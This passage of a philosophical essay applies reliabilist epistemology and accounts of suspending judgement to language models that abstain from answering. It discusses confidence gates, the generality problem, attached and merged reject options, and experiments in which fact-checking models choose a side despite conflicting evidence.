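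The second condition is useful for evaluating gates because it applies when a system has relevant information and doesn't use it. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a threshold on GPT-4o's confidence could have separated right answers from wrong ones better than its decisions to abstain did. If that confidence counts as evidence the model has, some of its abstentions fail Tang's test. It is harder to say whether information in a network's activations counts as the model's evidence, because reliabilists usually define evidence in terms of mental states, and nobody has established that activations are mental states.

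The first condition needs adjusting for open questions. A person should disbelieve a very unlikely proposition instead of suspending judgement about it, but disbelieving one candidate answer may leave the question open. As Wagner points out, somebody can rule out Jupiter and Saturn as the smallest planet and still be undecided among the other six. A gate can therefore be right to withhold an answer with only a 2% chance of being correct, because rejecting it doesn't supply a better one.

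### Is the faculty reliable, or the system?

Suppose the generator in the running example, which gets 600 of 1,000 questions right when it answers them all, has a stricter gate that lets through only 340 answers, of which 323 are right. The generator is still right 60% of the time, but the system is right on 95% of the questions it answers, which are about a third of the total. The table compares this system with three others.

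| | 60% faculty, no gate | 60% faculty, informative gate | 95% faculty, no gate | 95% faculty, random gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 1,000 | 340 | 1,000 | 340 |
| Right answers among those given | 60% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Right answers among all questions | 60% | 32% | 95% | 32% |
| Right answers among those withheld | none withheld | 42% | none withheld | 95% |

Whether the process is reliable depends on what we count as part of it. The faculty alone is 60% reliable, but the faculty and the gate together are 95% reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem. We can describe the process behind any belief in many ways, such as "sight", "sight in good light" or "sight followed by a careful check", and the success rate may depend on which description we use.

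The wider description is the natural one for evaluating the system's beliefs, because reliabilism counts the beliefs that a process produces, and a withheld verdict never becomes a belief. If someone accepts only the verdicts that pass the gate, 95% of the resulting beliefs will be true, however poor the faculty's other verdicts are. But that success rate belongs to the faculty and the gate together. If the person gets tired and stops checking, it falls to 60% even though the faculty hasn't changed.

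We could instead try to credit the faculty alone by limiting the process to the questions that pass the gate, on which the faculty is also right 95% of the time. This works if those questions share a feature other than passing the gate. If the gate accepts only what the person sees in good light, we can say that the person's sight is reliable in good light, and anyone can check whether the light is good. But if the gate uses an internal confidence score, there may be no way to identify those questions without using the gate. Calling the faculty reliable on them then just redescribes the whole system.

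The faculty still deserves credit for the 323 right answers, since the gate didn't produce any of them. The gate only keeps most of the wrong answers from accompanying them. The faculty's overall success rate is always an average of its rates on the answers given and withheld, weighted by how many fall into each group:

0.34 × 0.95 + 0.66 × 0.42 = 0.60.

A gate can change how right answers divide between the two groups, but it can't raise this average.

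Goldman's two measures don't identify the better faculty either. The second and fourth systems in the table have the same reliability and the same power, since both give 323 right answers and 17 wrong ones. Only their withheld verdicts distinguish them, as with the earlier pair that had identical benchmark scores.

Tang's account adds a separate assessment of the 660 abstentions. In the second system, 42% of the withheld answers would have been right. That rate is neither very high nor very low, so the abstentions may be justified if the system has no further information to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. An average of 42% could combine one group of answers that are nearly always right with another that are nearly always wrong. In the fourth system, 95% of the withheld answers would have been right, so its abstentions would be unjustified on Tang's account.

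### When a good answer should stay withheld

A person can have a reliable faculty and still be right not to rely on it. Littlejohn, in *Knowledge, justification, belief, and suspension*, imagines five friends who each vividly remember an event. They learn that somebody has given three of them a drug that badly affects such memories, but they can't tell which three. Littlejohn argues that the other two may still know what they remember. Even so, each friend has only a 40% chance of being one of those two, so all five should suspend judgement.

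The undrugged friends resemble the patient with good eyesight, except that withholding every answer is now the right policy. Suspending judgement on all five memories gives a J of 0, as withholding everything always does, but the friends have made no mistake, because they have no way to tell the good memories from the bad ones.

Littlejohn concludes that people can know something without being justified in believing it. In his view, a belief is justified only if it is probable enough that the believer is in a position to know. This is unusual because most philosophers treat justification as part of knowledge. One could resist his conclusion by saying that learning about the drug destroys the undrugged friends' knowledge, even though their memories are sound. The disagreement is about whether misleading evidence against a good faculty can take away the knowledge that faculty provides. This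 disagreement doesn't affect the advice to suspend judgement.

Littlejohn departs further from Chow's rule in cases like lotteries. Suppose one ticket in a million wins, and you are asked whether a particular ticket has lost. The answer "yes" is almost certain to be right, so under Chow's rule you should give it unless t is higher than 0.999999. Many philosophers hold that you can't know the ticket has lost from the odds alone. Littlejohn says that if they are right, you should suspend judgement, although you can still make an educated guess.

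Littlejohn admits he can't derive this advice from Sosa's account of success. He compares the problem with marking an exam, where we can know that the aim is to answer correctly without knowing how many marks a wrong answer should lose. Similarly, we can know that the best beliefs are true through competence without knowing whether suspending judgement is better than being right without knowledge. Littlejohn thinks it is, but says he lacks a good theoretical argument for the ranking. He thinks Sosa's approach also faces the challenge of explaining how suspension can be irrational, and refers to a 2019 paper by Lisa Miracchi on this.

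For most uses of a language model, Chow's rule seems the better guide here. A user who wants to know whether to throw away a lottery ticket is well served by an answer that is almost certain to be right. But Littlejohn also argues that we shouldn't blame or punish people on statistical evidence alone. If 99% of the claims from one address are fraudulent, a new claim from there is probably fraudulent too, but that may not entitle an insurer to accuse the claimant. A gate based only on the probability of being right can't represent this objection.

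### Do machines that abstain suspend judgement?

Schuster (2024), in *Abstaining Machine Learning*, compares these ideas with classifiers that have a reject option. Whether abstaining is itself a verdict depends on how engineers build the gate, the part that decides when to abstain. In an attached system, a classifier might label photographs of dogs by breed while a separate gate decides whether to withhold the label. In a merged system, one network learns to choose among the breeds and abstention.

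Schuster argues that only merged systems suspend judgement. In an attached system, the classifier selects a breed, and the gate then determines whether that answer is certain enough. Abstaining therefore does not reflect indecision about the breed. It is also doubtful that the gate is assessing its own evidence, since the classifier and the gate could be two separate systems.

Merged systems also differ in how they are trained. Developers can label some training images, such as blurred ones, "abstain". The network then learns abstention as one of the correct answers, so choosing it resembles judging that a question has no definite answer. Alternatively, developers can leave the labels alone and penalize abstention less than an error, so that the network learns to abstain when an answer would be too risky. Schuster thinks this second method is closest to how a person suspends judgement for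 lack of evidence.

Schuster considers only classifiers with a fixed list of answers, but the same division applies to language models. Filtering a model's answers by semantic entropy is an attached gate. TruthRL is a merged gate, since the same model learns from rewards both to answer and to abstain. R-Tuning is closer to labelled abstention, although in Wei and colleagues' version the label "I don't know" depends on the model's failures, not on a defect in the question.

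The argument against attached systems seems too strong. Selecting a candidate is not the same as deciding that it is true. The patient at the eye chart can name E as the best guess and still be undecided between E and F. A classifier that gives "husky" a probability of 51% has selected a label, but there is little reason to say that it has decided that the label is correct. Asking whether a candidate is certain enough is also close to the risk assessment that Sosa considers essential to suspension, so on his account the gate's second question makes it more like suspension.

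Schuster's other point, that the classifier and the gate may be separate systems, raises the same issue as the faculty that is right 60% of the time. Whether the system is assessing its own evidence, or something else is assessing it, depends on whether we count the gate as part of the system.

Schuster prefers merged systems partly because they are closer to how humans suspend judgment. But this resemblance doesn't predict performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy, applied from outside the model, worked about as well as TruthRL for choosing which answers to withhold.

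### Issuing a verdict and being entitled to commit it

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, distinguishes producing a judgement from making it the system's official output. This distinction holds whether or not a machine has beliefs. People can believe something without being entitled to assert it, as when a juror has a private opinion halfway through a trial. Under Xu's separation principle, different components of a machine should carry out the two acts.

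Xu tested language models that check claims against evidence and classify the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. According to the evidence, they don't in healthy people, but there was a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a confidence threshold would have let that answer through.

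The panel chose "supports" or "refutes" for 28 of 150 claims with conflicting evidence, or 18.7%. Four newer models, tested individually, did so for 21% to 48%. The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail and gave three examples of its use. With a neutral prompt, the newer models' rates rose to between 59% and 64%. These rates depend on the dataset's labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

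To find out whether the models had detected the conflict, Xu asked them in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two models' results met Xu's conditions for a valid test. Both models detected the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier chosen a side despite it, and reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where they had correctly chosen a side. The information was therefore often available to them but didn't determine their reply.

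The evidence for separating the two acts in practice is weaker. Xu added a component that blocked one-sided replies when it found mixed evidence, but the improvement over a confidence threshold was small enough to be due to chance. Such a component must also be accurate, and using this one alone to classify the claims cut accuracy on those with one-sided evidence from 78% to 39%.

Xu calls the models' mistake an error of commitment, but it is also a wrong answer, because the correct label in the dataset was "Conflicting", one of the four possible labels. Ling and colleagues' logic problems had the same ambiguity, since "Unknown" could mean either that the model was unsure or that the facts didn't settle the conclusion.

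Withholding an answer seems to be a decision about a verdict rather than a verdict itself. "The evidence conflicts" and "nobody can know this" are claims that a generator can get right or wrong. A decision not to release an answer makes no claim about the question, so it can only be wise or unwise given the risk. "I don't know" is hard to score because a model may use it either to make a claim about the question or to withhold an answer. An evaluator can separate the two by offering "this question has no answer" and "I would rather not answer" as different replies, though the wording may affect how often models choose each one.

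The comparison with people also fails on the question of agency. Sosa holds that people judge freely and are responsible for their judgements, whereas a heart doesn't choose to pump blood. A review of *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the book never explains this difference in structural terms. A mechanism's performance can also be accurate, adroit and apt. If the review is right, a well-designed gate could meet all of Sosa's structural conditions for suspension, and we still wouldn't know whether the machine was responsible for withholding the answer.

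A more practical difference is that a person's suspension of judgement can last. Jane keeps her commitment through the trial and returns to the question after the last witness has spoken. When a language model abstains, there is usually nothing to make it return to the question. If a user asks again in a new conversation, the model may happen to answer, even without new evidence. For a model to put off judgement as Jane does, its operator would have to store the open question and the condition for returning to it, then prompt the model again when that condition is met.
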